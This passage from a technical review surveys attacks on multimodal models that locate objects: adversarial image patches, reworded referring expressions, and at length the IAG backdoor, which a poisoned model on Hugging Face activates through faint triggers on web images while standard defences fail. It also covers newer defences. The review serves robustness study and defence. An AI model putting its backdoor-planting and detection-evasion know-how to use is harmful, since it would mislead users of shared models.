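These figures all describe a single model from 2023. They also assume that the attacker has the model's weights, though the embedding attack needs only the vision encoder's. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that attacking the encoder alone takes far less computation than attacking through the whole model, but that existing encoder attacks transfer poorly to models with a different encoder.

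Gao and colleagues tested only one budget, and it is large. Attacks can weaken at very different rates as the budget shrinks. In the work on Qwen3-VL, the token method's success rate fell from 72% at 16/255 to 8.7% at 2/255, whereas a budget of 2/255 was enough to lower ReCLIP's accuracy by 20 to 26 points. The MiniGPT-v2 experiment also lacks a control with random noise of the same size, although noise alone would probably lower accuracy by far less than 50 or 60 points.

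MiniGPT-v2 had no defence, and results on other tasks suggest that one could help even at 16/255. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) applied a defence called R-Adapt to LLaVA and attacked it at that budget on 300 COCO photographs. After the attack, 38.7% of captions still identified the original object when the defence had been trained with perturbations of 4/255, and 85.3% did when it had been trained with 16/255. However, grounding requires the model to put a box in the right place as well as recognise the object, which captioning does not test.

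Malik and colleagues recovered much of LLaVA's performance in describing images and answering questions by applying random transformations to each image before passing it to the model. The attacker knew the model's weights but not the transformations, so the attack was not adaptive. In grounding, if a transformation moved the object, the system would also have to convert the predicted coordinates back to the original image.

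### Newer models

As of October 2026, no published paper on test-time image attacks appears to report results on the RefCOCO splits for a newer MLLM. The accuracy that Qwen3-VL or its successors would lose on each split is therefore unknown.

The closest experiment on the boxes that recent models produce uses different photographs. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) trained one patch for each of five small MLLMs, with full access to the weights. Each patch is a square texture pasted digitally onto the middle of a person. Its sides are half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. On the man in the red cap, it would measure 100 by 100 pixels and cover a sixth of his box. The attack can change pixels inside the patch by any amount, so it has no equivalent of the 16/255 budget.

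Each test photograph contains exactly one person, and the model has to find "the person", so it does not need to tell similar objects apart, which is the main difficulty of RefCOCO. To separate the effect of the texture from that of covering the body, Liang and colleagues counted only photographs in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square. The next table gives the percentage of those photographs on which the patch made the model fail, and how it failed.

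| Model | Start of the box in the output | All failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | opening token | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | opening token | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | ordinary text | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | ordinary text | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | ordinary text | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 |

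The attack lowers the probability that the model begins a box. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 open each box with a particular token, and without it they return no box. The other three models write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always produce a box, so the attack can only displace it. Their failure rates may be lower because the attack is poorly suited to their output format, much as the text attack on MiniGPT-v2 did less harm than it could have.

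Qwen3-VL's boxes were also less stable than its 20.1% failure rate suggests. When Liang and colleagues raised the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9, the failure rate rose to 95.6%. The patch had disturbed nearly all the boxes that were accurate with the grey square, but most of them still met the 0.5 threshold.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. The patch for MiniCPM-V 4.6 succeeded on 9.2% of the photographs with the prompt used to train the patch, which began "Locate the person", and on 42.7% with one that began "Identify the person". For LFM2.5-VL, one change of prompt reduced the success rate from 14.3% to 1.6%. The same model can therefore look robust or fragile depending on the prompt.

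For newer MLLMs, the closest results on the RefCOCO family use misleading text rather than altered images. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested versions of Qwen and InternVL models on the 9,602 expressions of the RefCOCOg test set, adding false statements about where the object was. The drop in accuracy varied widely between models, and some models moved their boxes in the direction the false statement gave.

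## Changing only the description

Researchers who test grounding models through the text alone use "adversarial" in two senses. Some alter existing expressions without changing the correct answer, and measure how much accuracy the model loses. Others write new expressions that they intend to be hard for every model, which gives a single score with no clean accuracy to compare it with. A fall from 89% to 68% on reworded expressions shows that a model is unstable, but a score of 68% on new expressions may only show that they are hard.

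### Removing properties from an expression

The joint attacks on image and text did not check whether the new wording still described only the same object in the image. *Adversarial Testing for Visual Grounding via Image-Aware Property Reduction* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents PEELING, a method built around this check. PEELING shortens an expression and keeps the result only if it still singles out one object in that image.

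Shortening a description has an advantage over replacing its words, because a description usually stays true when it loses a property. A blue bag with a D logo, for example, is still a blue bag. PEELING therefore only has to check that the shorter description doesn't also fit other objects. Some descriptions are exceptions, such as "the second man from the left", which makes no sense without "from the left".

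In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the expression is "blue bag with a D logo". ChatGPT, with ten labelled examples in its prompt, splits the expression into an object ("bag") and two properties ("blue" and "with a D logo"). PEELING then forms every combination of the object and its properties that omits at least one property. An expression with $n$ properties has $2^n - 1$ such combinations, which here are "bag", "blue bag" and "bag with a D logo".

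PEELING then checks each candidate with OFA-VQA, a model that answers questions about images. The questions are how many such objects the image contains, whether there is more than one, and whether any is a reflection. A candidate passes only if the answers are one, no and no. The photograph shows several bags, so "bag" should fail. Either property distinguishes the target bag from the others, so the two longer candidates should pass.

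PEELING next rewords the shortened expression. It translates the text into German and back, replaces a random word with a synonym, and mistypes one letter. For example, "blue bag" becomes "blue hamdbag". Given this expression, OFA-VG, the grounding model under test, put its box in the wrong place, and Chang and colleagues concluded that it had overlooked "blue".

PEELING does not query OFA-VG while preparing a test, whereas VLAttack tries one wording after another until the model fails. PEELING's results are therefore closer to an average over short and careless descriptions than to a worst case. The checker, OFA-VQA, may also make the tests easier, because it and OFA-VG are both fine-tuned from OFA and may misread the same images. If OFA-VQA counts two blue bags where there is only one, PEELING discards an expression that OFA-VG would probably have got wrong.

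### The loss on OFA-VG

Chang and colleagues' MultiModal Impact score (MMI) is the loss as a percentage of clean accuracy. The last two columns of the table give the MMI when PEELING only removes properties and when it only rewords the description. The loss is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PEELING | Loss in points | MMI | MMI, removal only | MMI, rewording only |
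|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 89.3 | 68.0 | 21.3 | 23.9 | 14.6 | 17.6 |
| RefCOCO+ | 84.4 | 64.0 | 20.4 | 24.2 | 14.2 | 17.4 |
| RefCOCOg | 86.5 | 72.7 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 7.7 |

On all three datasets, typing errors, synonyms and back-translation reduced accuracy more than removing properties did. On RefCOCOg, removal alone lowered accuracy by only about 4 points. Both kinds of change together lowered it by more than the sum of their separate effects (16.0% against 12.3%), perhaps because a typing error matters more when few words are left.

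Chang and colleagues also replaced words in the descriptions using CAT, a BERT-based method borrowed from the testing of translation systems. This lowered accuracy by 9.2% on RefCOCO, 9.7% on RefCOCO+ and 14.6% on RefCOCOg. Word replacement therefore affected RefCOCOg most, as in the VLAttack tests, but removing a property affected it least, because its longer expressions retain more of the description.

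The clean scores are an imperfect baseline because they cover the whole test set, while PEELING's tests cover only the expressions it could shorten. In manual samples of 500 expressions per dataset, an average of 46.2% contained a property they did not need. Chang and colleagues do not report OFA-VG's accuracy on the original wording of the shortened expressions, which would be the right comparison. Their splits are also unusual. The RefCOCO "test set" has 10,834 expressions, the same number as the standard val split, and the RefCOCO+ one has 10,615, the same number as test A and test B combined. The results therefore do not separate people from other objects.

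The human check is a strength of the study. A senior researcher and two doctoral students judged 100 random tests per dataset, and repeated this three times with new samples. They found 92.1% of the tests valid on average, and 90.0% on RefCOCO. Even if OFA-VG failed every invalid RefCOCO test, its accuracy on the valid ones would be 68.0/0.900, or 75.6%. The loss would then be 13.7 points instead of 21.3, so invalid tests can explain little more than a third of the measured loss.

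Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned OFA-VG on four fifths of the tests and scored it on the rest. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 80.5% on RefCOCO, from 64.0% to 86.9% on RefCOCO+ and from 72.9% to 91.8% on RefCOCOg. On RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, the fine-tuned model did better on the altered expressions than the original model did on unaltered ones. Familiarity with the images may account for part of that improvement, because the tests were divided at random and expressions about the same photograph could appear in both the training and scoring sets.

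Zhang, Wei and Wang (2023), in *A Critical Robustness Evaluation for Referring Expression Comprehension Methods*, object that researchers using the RefCOCO family compete on accuracy without a shared measure of robustness. They propose a dataset and benchmark for word-level attacks and use it to test several of the stronger earlier methods. Without a shared measure, PEELING is hard to compare with the text-only attacks on OFA in the VLAttack paper. The VLAttack success rates count only expressions that OFA originally got right, whereas PEELING's MMI compares accuracy on two different sets of expressions.

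### Edits that change the correct answer

Two test sets are called Ref-Adv. Akula, Gella and colleagues published one in 2020, in *Words Aren't Enough, Their Order Matters*, and Dong, Yang and colleagues published the other in 2026.

In a human study of the RefCOCOg test set, Akula and colleagues found that word order was not needed to identify the target in 83.7% of the items. They separated these items from the remaining 16.3%, and also had crowdworkers edit expressions so that a different object became the right answer. For example, an edit could turn "the dog to the left of the man" into "the man to the left of the dog". A model that treats an expression as an unordered set of words will return the same box for both, so it can get only one right.

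PEELING's edits leave the target unchanged, so a model that hardly reacts to the text scores well. The same model scores badly on Akula and colleagues' test set, where the edits change the target. A high score on only one of the two tests is therefore weak evidence of understanding.

Some systems turn the expression into a short program to try to ensure that every part of it is used. *VIRO* (2026) presents one that verifies its reasoning as it runs, and reports 64.2% accuracy on a set of reordered expressions that matches the description of Akula and colleagues' Ref-Adv. Earlier program-based systems did much worse, often because they did not produce a program that would run.

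*NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) scores each property of each candidate object separately. For "brown dog", it uses a vision-language model to estimate how likely the object is to be brown and how likely it is to be a dog, then keeps the lower score, so that a brown horse does not score highly for its colour alone. On CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, this raised accuracy from the underlying model's 90.25% to 92.65%. Accuracy rose most on counting, by 12.5 points, but fell by 6.7 points on comparisons of attributes.

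### Expressions written around a near match

*Ref-Adv*, the 2026 benchmark, consists of new expressions for photographs from COCO and OpenImages. Dong and colleagues chose images with at least three objects of the same category. In each image they looked for a hard distractor, an object that fits part of the target's description.

Suppose an image shows three men, one in a red cap, one in a blue cap and one bareheaded. If the man in the red cap is the target, the man in the blue cap is the hard distractor. GPT-4o is given the image with a number on each man. It first lists what separates the two capped men from the third, then what separates them from each other. From these lists it writes an expression that uses as few details as possible to identify the target, such as "the man in a cap that is not blue". The cap excludes the bareheaded man, and "not blue" excludes the hard distractor.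 When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o for an expression in a single step, it tended to add unnecessary details.

Three annotators then tried to find the object and judged whether the expression was correct and unambiguous. Only 18.7% of GPT-4o's expressions satisfied all three. The annotators saw the correct box before giving their final verdict, so their agreement does not measure how often people find the object unaided. People wrote another part of the benchmark.

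| Dataset | Words per expression | Distractors of the same category | Expressions with negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 3.6 | 3.99 | 0.99% |
| RefCOCO+ | 3.6 | 3.96 | 3.36% |
| RefCOCOg | 8.4 | 1.64 | 1.41% |
| 2026 benchmark | 11.5 | 4.01 | 21.25% |

The 2026 benchmark has almost the same average number of distractors as RefCOCO. However, it always has at least two, while most RefCOCO cases have only one and a few crowded images raise the average.

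The next table compares accuracy on the older datasets with accuracy on the benchmark. For the two newer models, the last column is for Ref-Adv-s, a public subset of 1,142 expressions, and the RefCOCO-family scores are those *ReferFlow* reports.

| Model | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3-14B | 92.0 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 92.7 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 58.3 |
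| Qwen3-VL-2B | 87.4 | 78.1 | 84.9 | 23.5 (subset) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.5 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 67.3 (subset) |

Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3.5-27B are 5 points apart on RefCOCO but 44 points apart on the subset. Further increases in size bring little, since the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scores 68.0%. Part of Qwen3-VL-2B's deficit seems to lie in reasoning rather than vision, since a version with the same number of parameters that reasons at length before answering scores 44.4%.

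GPT-4o scored highest on the full benchmark, at 63.7%, but it had two advantages. It chose among numbered objects that another program had outlined, while most of the other models had to write their own coordinates. It had also written many of the benchmark's expressions, using images with similar number labels.

Negation alone does not explain the difficulty. *FORUM* reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 57.5% on the subset's expressions with negation and 48.7% on the rest, averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Length does not explain it either, since Qwen3.5-27B reaches 90.2% on the much longer expressions of Ref-L4, the benchmark of Chen and colleagues. When an image contains few similar objects, a long description gives a model many details by which to find the right one. Object size may contribute, since the same error in pixels lowers IoU more for a small box, and the smallest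 objects in the 2026 benchmark are about 30 pixels across, compared with 83 or more in the RefCOCO family.

### Combining the answers of several models

A model that falls for a hard distractor often repeats the mistake when asked again. The method that *FORUM* presents asks three models from different developers instead: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Gemma-4-31B and Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-30B. It groups boxes whose IoU is at least 0.5 and keeps the group that the most models support. From this group $R$ it returns the box that overlaps the others most:

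$$b^* = \arg\max_{c \in R} \sum_{c' \in R} \operatorname{IoU}(c, c').$$

In one example, the expression describes a car that is not silver. Nemotron chooses a silver car, the other two models choose the right one, and the method follows the majority. Because the majority group has only two boxes, both have the same total overlap, so the method takes the box from the model that comes first in a fixed order.

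| Accuracy on the public subset | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.75 | IoU 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the best of the three | 65.1 | 55.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.0 | 55.6 | 34.2 |
| Average of the agreeing boxes | 70.2 | 57.7 | 16.7 |
| *FORUM*'s method | 69.8 | 59.2 | 37.2 |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the combination scores 4.7 points higher than its best member and 1.8 points higher than the much larger Qwen3.5. Averaging the coordinates does slightly better at this threshold but fails at 0.9, because Nemotron draws loose boxes that shift the average off the object. On RefCOCO+, the method raises Qwen3.6's accuracy from 87.8% to 89.0% on val, from 91.8% to 92.5% on test A and from 79.3% to 81.5% on test B.

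Disagreement between models is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. With a different trio of more evenly matched models, the answer was right 31% of the time when only one model supported it, 60% when two did and 85% when all three did. Asking a single model the same question repeatedly is less informative. In 39 cases, Qwen3.5-27B gave a consistent answer in at least seven of eight attempts while the other two models disagreed with it. It was right in only a third of those cases.

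The three models still share many mistakes. Separately, Qwen3.6, Gemma and Nemotron fail on 34.9%, 35.3% and 48.5% of the subset. If their errors were independent, all three would fail together on 6% of it. The combined method fails on about 30% of the subset, and in 72% of those cases none of the models found the object. All three therefore fail together on about 22% of the subset, nearly four times the rate expected if their errors were independent. *FORUM* nevertheless calls errors across model families "weakly correlated", with a coefficient of 0.47 compared with 0.63 within a family. All three models may choose the same near match. Tiny objects and faulty annotations would also produce shared failures.

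### How much of the expression a RefCOCO score depends on

Dong and colleagues tested how models perform without all the information in the original expression. In one test, they replaced every expression with "the one". In another, they shuffled the words of each expression. In a third, a language model removed one randomly chosen descriptor and rewrote the sentence. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B in per cent.

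| Text given to the model | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full expression | 92.7 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 58.3 |
| One descriptor removed | 88.0 | 83.6 | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| Words in random order | 82.8 | 78.2 | 75.3 | 41.5 |
| "the one" | 35.1 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 21.4 |

Without any description, the model still finds more than a third of the targets in the older datasets, and InternVL-3-14B does about as well. Dong and colleagues suspect that this is because models learn regularities when training and test images come from the same source. The model could also succeed by picking the most conspicuous object, if the annotated targets tend to be conspicuous. Either way, a model that keeps a third of its accuracy under a text attack may no longer be using the text at all.

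The category name alone cannot account for the remaining accuracy. Every RefCOCO image contains at least two objects of the target's category, so a model that chose among them at random would be right at most half the time. But the noun in the expression is often more specific than the category. COCO puts men, women and children in one category, "person", and the word "woman" is enough to identify the target if everyone else in the picture is a man.

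The scrambled expressions show that newer models do use word order. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 14.6 points on RefCOCOg and InternVL-3-14B lost 13.6. Some of the loss may reflect the oddity of scrambled text, but a model that ignored order would have lost almost nothing. Akula and colleagues' human study found that order matters for only 16.3% of that test set, so a model could ignore it and still score above 80%. Order often affects meaning through function words such as "behind" and "of", which other researchers treat as a weakness that image attacks exploit.

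The results with a missing descriptor give little support to the conclusion Dong and colleagues draw from them, that their benchmark allows far fewer shortcuts. If an expression contains nothing superfluous, removing a descriptor should leave at least two objects that fit. A model that had relied on the full expression would then have to guess, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy should fall from 58.3% to about 29%, but it fell only to 51.9%. Either many expressions contain more than they need, or the model often found the object without the missing descriptor. The loss of 6.4 points is also not much larger than the 4.6 to 5.3 points lost on the older datasets.

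The small loss on RefCOCO is almost as surprising. In Chang and colleagues' samples, more than half of the expressions contained no redundant property. Some of these are just a noun, so there is nothing to remove, but "man on left" should become ambiguous when shortened to "man". A model that then picks the most prominent man will often be right, which fits the results for "the one".

The tests suggest that high accuracy on RefCOCO requires a model to match a noun and usually one descriptor to the right object. RefCOCO expressions average 3.6 words, so the noun and descriptor are often the whole expression, and calling this a "shortcut" is misleading. On RefCOCOg, where expressions are longer and there are fewer competing objects, a model can ignore much of the text and still be right. High accuracy on either dataset is not good evidence that a model can combine several conditions when each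 of them also fits another object, and scores on the 2026 benchmark suggest that many models with high RefCOCO accuracy cannot do so reliably. A defence could therefore restore most of a model's RefCOCO accuracy after an attack by recovering the noun and one conspicuous property, while the model still failed on longer descriptions.

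## A backdoor planted in training

The attacks described so far change the image or expression given to an unmodified model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with training instead. The model then locates objects normally unless an image contains a hidden trigger, in which case it returns the box of an object the attacker has chosen. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *IAG*, built such a backdoor for MLLMs that write box coordinates. The figures below come from the version of the paper revised for CVPR 2026.

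Let $M$ be the backdoored model, $x$ an image, $t$ the user's expression and $b$ the correct box. The attacker describes a target $o$, whose box is $b_o$, and adds a trigger $r(x,o)$ to the image. The backdoor works if

$$M(x, t) = b, \qquad M(x + r(x,o),\, t) = b_o.$$

Suppose a dog stands beside the two men in the photograph and the user asks for "the man in the red cap". The model returns the man's box if the photograph is unaltered, but the dog's box if the attacker has added the trigger for "the dog".

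The attacker must first fine-tune a public model and upload it to a site such as Hugging Face, where others download it. Later they must put a triggered image in front of the model, for example on a web page that it reads. This second step takes much less computation than PGD because a small network, which the attacker trained with the model, produces each trigger in one pass. The whole attack adds at most 60 milliseconds to the model's response time.

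### How much of the training the attacker controls

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors in MLLMs, separates attackers who can only add poisoned examples to a dataset from those who run the training. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) places IAG in the second, more demanding group, because its trigger generator must be trained together with the model.

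The attack may not need joint training, however. When Li and colleagues trained the generator first and the model afterwards, InternVL-2.5 still returned the attacker's box for 50.1% of triggered images from RefCOCO val, compared with 66.9% after joint training. On RefCOCOg val, separate training lowered the rate from 50.2% to 24.2%. An attacker might therefore be able to prepare the images in advance and plant them in someone else's dataset, though nobody has tested this for grounding. Lin and colleagues did something similar for image captions, with an attacker who only contributes data and chooses the false caption later.

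A company that adapts models for customers could also plant a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) studies this case for Grounding DINO. The trigger makes the detector mislabel or overlook an object.

### Fixed and changing triggers

The simplest trigger is a fixed patch. In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL to point at a 20-pixel-wide square of noise wherever it appeared on a screenshot, by poisoning 10% of the training examples. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on clean screenshots fell from 79.0% to 78.7%, and when the patch was present, the model pointed at it in 94.8% of cases.

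A fixed patch leaves regularities that a defender can look for. Every poisoned image contains nearly the same pattern, and in many backdoors the model's answer is always the same too. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) used such regularities to expose several attacks on captioning and question answering. One of their tests perturbs a suspicious image with clean images and checks whether the answer changes, because a triggered answer hardly varies with the picture. Another deletes words that do not fit the sentence, which cut the success rate of a backdoor called TrojVLM from 98.2% to 1.8%.

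IAG has neither regularity. Its generator spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture, and the pattern depends on both the image and the target, so there is no recurring patch to find or cover up. The answer also changes from image to image and is a plausible box around a real object. Li and colleagues infer from their image-similarity scores that people would not notice the trigger. The scores imply that pixel values typically change by about 6 on the scale from 0 to 255.

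In their examples, the wording of a poisoned answer can reveal the attack. When a user asks for a microwave, the answer begins with "A woman" and gives the woman's box. Software could compare the object named in the answer with the one requested, but Li and colleagues did not test this check. An attacker could get round it by training the model to repeat the user's words, and it would be impossible in a program that keeps only the coordinates.

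The pattern may also be detectable. When InternVL-2.5 received the pattern without the photograph, it still returned the target's box in 63.0% of cases on RefCOCO val. The pattern must therefore carry information about where the target is, as well as what it is. Patterns from one generator may share statistical traits even if no two look alike, and a detector might learn those traits.

### Success and clean accuracy side by side

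Li and colleagues planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5 (7B), InternVL-2.5 (8B) and Ferret (7B) by poisoning 5% of the training data. In each poisoned image, they picked one annotated object as the target, asked about a different object, and gave the target's box as the answer. An attack succeeds if the predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with the target's box. The table gives clean accuracy before and after the backdoor, and the attack success rate, all in per cent.

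| Split | LLaVA: clean, before / after | Success | InternVL: clean, before / after | Success | Ferret: clean, before / after | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO val | 82.1 / 80.7 | 58.9 | 90.3 / 89.5 | 66.9 | 87.5 / 85.3 | 48.9 |
| RefCOCO test A | 86.0 / 83.3 | 63.2 | 94.5 / 92.8 | 66.7 | 91.4 / 89.7 | 51.5 |
| RefCOCO test B | 76.7 / 74.9 | 58.0 | 85.9 / 84.7 | 66.3 | 82.5 / 81.0 | 43.2 |
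| RefCOCO+ val | 69.6 / 71.4 | 54.7 | 85.2 / 84.1 | 68.1 | 80.8 / 78.5 | 40.7 |
| RefCOCO+ test A | 81.4 / 80.8 | 62.1 | 91.5 / 90.2 | 71.2 | 87.4 / 85.6 | 46.1 |
| RefCOCO+ test B | 61.8 / 63.0 | 45.8 | 78.8 / 77.0 | 66.2 | 73.1 / 68.9 | 34.5 |
| RefCOCOg val | 78.0 / 77.6 | 47.3 | 86.7 / 84.6 | 50.2 | 83.9 / 81.7 | 35.3 |
| RefCOCOg test | 78.2 / 77.0 | 44.6 | 87.6 / 86.1 | 49.0 | 84.8 / 82.0 | 35.6 |

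The backdoor reduced clean accuracy by an average of 0.6 points for LLaVA, 1.4 for InternVL and 2.3 for Ferret over the eight splits. Ferret lost 4.2 points on RefCOCO+ test B and 4.0 on the test set of Flickr30k Entities, another dataset of photographs and phrases, although Li and colleagues describe the loss as less than 3%.

Only LLaVA's figures isolate the effect of the poisoning, because its "before" score comes from the same model fine-tuned on clean data. For InternVL and Ferret, the "before" scores are the ones their developers reported, where available, so part of the loss may come from the extra fine-tuning.

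The attack was often more successful on people than on other objects. On RefCOCO+, the gap between test A (people) and test B (other objects) was 16 points for LLaVA and 12 for Ferret. Dividing the attack's success rate by the backdoored model's clean accuracy removes most of the gap, giving 77% on test A and 73% on test B for LLaVA, and 54% and 50% for Ferret. The backdoor probably relies on the model's own ability to locate objects, so the attack succeeds less often where the model is less accurate on clean inputs.

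Flexible targeting seems to make the attack less reliable. On web page screenshots from the ShowUI dataset, where a page can hold hundreds of possible targets, IAG succeeded in only 26% to 35% of cases. Ye and colleagues' fixed patch did far better on screenshots, but it must be placed where the attacker wants the model to click.

The threat does not depend on the details of IAG's generator. Li and colleagues adapted Imperio, an older image-classifier attack with a simpler generator, and it reached 65.5% on RefCOCO val with InternVL, compared with 66.9% for IAG. On RefCOCOg val, Imperio scored slightly higher, at 52.4% compared with 50.2%.

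The attack also needs little poisoned data. Cutting the poisoned share from 5% to 1% lowered IAG's success rate by only about 5 points. Models may need fewer examples to learn an image-wide pattern than a small patch. In *BackdoorVLM*, with about 1% of the data poisoned, a faint image blended over the whole picture made LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer in 97.3% of cases, while a small patch never did. On Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were 64.3% for the blended image and 5.2% for the patch.

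To show that the attack needs a poisoned model, Li and colleagues trained the generator against unaltered models, and the attack succeeded in only about 4% of cases on RefCOCO. Their comparison with PGD is less convincing. PGD reached 3.9% on LLaVA and 5.4% on InternVL, but its budget of 8/255 was split into 50 steps, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. With twice the budget and much larger steps, Gao and colleagues made MiniGPT-v2 return another object's box about 30% of the time without altering its training.

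### Why the validation score looks normal

Suppose a share $p$ of the test images contains the trigger. If $A$ is the model's accuracy on clean images and $A'$ its accuracy on triggered ones, the measured score is

$$(1-p)A + pA'.$$

The standard splits contain no triggered images, so $p$ is zero and the score equals $A$, however low $A'$ is. For InternVL on RefCOCO val, $A$ is 89.5%. The model returned another object's box for 66.9% of the triggered images, so $A'$ is at most about 33%, unless those boxes heavily overlap the correct ones. Even if 1% of test images contained a trigger, the score would fall by only about 0.6 points.

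A user who downloads the model usually has no clean copy to compare it with. If they had one, they would find a difference of 0.8 points on RefCOCO val, which ordinary fine-tuning could also cause. On RefCOCO+ val, the backdoored LLaVA scored 1.8 points higher than the clean one. A tester needs triggered images to measure the attack success rate, and only the attacker has the generator that makes them.

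InternVL also did worse on other tasks after the backdoor was planted. Its score fell from 65.0 to 62.1 on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about photographs, and from 82.7 to 78.4 on MMBench, a broader test. These losses are larger than those on grounding, but training on any grounding dataset might cause them. Li and colleagues give no scores for a version fine-tuned on clean grounding data, so we can't tell how much of the loss is due to the backdoor.

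### Eight defences tried by the attackers

Li and colleagues tried eight defences on the backdoored InternVL. The table gives the success rate and clean accuracy, in per cent, on two of the three validation sets they used.

| Defence | What it does or looks for | RefCOCO+: success | Clean | RefCOCOg: success | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 68.1 | 84.1 | 50.2 | 84.6 |
| Spectral Signature | finds training examples with unusual features and removes them | 67.5 | 83.2 | 50.8 | 84.8 |
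| Beatrix | finds inputs whose features correlate in unusual ways | 67.2 | 82.9 | 54.2 | 83.2 |
| Mean filter | blurs fine pixel patterns | 68.2 | 83.5 | 49.1 | 82.1 |
| Median filter | removes isolated odd pixels | 68.5 | 84.5 | 48.5 | 82.7 |
| JPEG compression | discards fine detail | 61.6 | 72.8 | 41.4 | 82.0 |
| Retraining on clean data | overwrites the planted behaviour | 63.9 | 84.2 | 47.2 | 84.1 |
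| 8-bit quantisation | rounds the weights | 67.5 | 83.6 | 50.1 | 83.6 |
| PAR | disturbs the image features, then restores accuracy by further training | 67.8 | 83.2 | 50.9 | 82.6 |

No defence lowered the attack's success rate by more than 9 percentage points. Spectral Signature also needs the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads only the weights does not have. PAR comes from work on CLIP, which does not output bounding boxes.

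JPEG compression had the largest effect. Li and colleagues dismiss it because it lowers clean accuracy by about 15 points, but that figure holds only for RefCOCO, where clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 75.0% and the attack's success rate from 66.9% to 58.3%. On RefCOCOg, compression lowered the success rate by 8.8 points and clean accuracy by only 2.6. All three datasets use COCO photographs, so the images are unlikely to explain why clean accuracy fell over five times as much on RefCOCO as on RefCOCOg. The cause may be the separately trained models or the way the test was run.

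The attack's designers also chose and configured these defences, so they had little reason to look for the settings that would work best against it. Their results show that standard defences at ordinary settings do not stop IAG, but are weaker evidence of what a determined defender could achieve. As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a test of any defence against IAG.

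### Later defences

Work on other backdoors supports the finding that retraining on clean data is a weak defence. When Ye and colleagues had poisoned only the language model, retraining on clean data equal to 30% of the original set cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 40%. Retraining made little difference when they had poisoned the vision part, even with clean data equal to 50% of the original set.

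Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, offer an explanation. They compared how clean and poisoned fine-tuning change a model's weights. Most of the changes point in similar directions in both cases, but the poisoned model has at least one direction almost at right angles to all the clean ones. Removing it stopped the backdoor. Four older defences, including clean fine-tuning, left at least 93% of the change along such directions in place.

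Their method, OrthoPurify, begins by fine-tuning the original public model for a few steps on a small clean dataset, to learn which directions are normal. If $\Delta W$ is the change that the suspect fine-tuning made to the weights $W$, and the columns of $D$ are the abnormal directions, the repaired weights are

$$W' = W - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}.$$

OrthoPurify cut the success rate of six attacks to near zero on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. One of them, ISSBA, uses an invisible trigger that differs for every image, so a changing trigger alone does not defeat the method. But all six attacks make the model produce one fixed phrase, in captions or answers to questions. IAG teaches the model to find any object the attacker names. This may use more directions than producing a fixed phrase does, or the same directions as normal grounding.

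*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CleanSight, a defence that inspects each input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researchers found that a trigger draws the model's attention away from the user's text and towards the image. CleanSight flags inputs with an abnormally high ratio of image to text attention and makes the model ignore the image regions responsible. The researchers also found that changing pixels barely weakens such backdoors, which is consistent with the filters' poor results against IAG.

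CleanSight's tests also include ISSBA, but again only with a fixed phrase, and with half of the fine-tuning data poisoned instead of IAG's 5%. Grounding could be a harder case. In an example from Li and colleagues, the trigger moves the vision encoder's attention from the man the user asked for to the woman the attacker chose. A normal grounding query should also focus attention on a single object, so this may not look abnormal. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) addresses poisoning rates as low as 5%, with a training method based on how much the model's outputs differ between altered views of an image. Its tests cover two tasks and six attacks, but they do not show whether the method would stop IAG.

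Anyone who uses a developer's original weights can detect later tampering by comparing the downloaded file with the official one. This check does not help people who want a version that a third party has fine-tuned, because its weights are supposed to differ from the original.

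## Attacks on models that locate buttons on a screen

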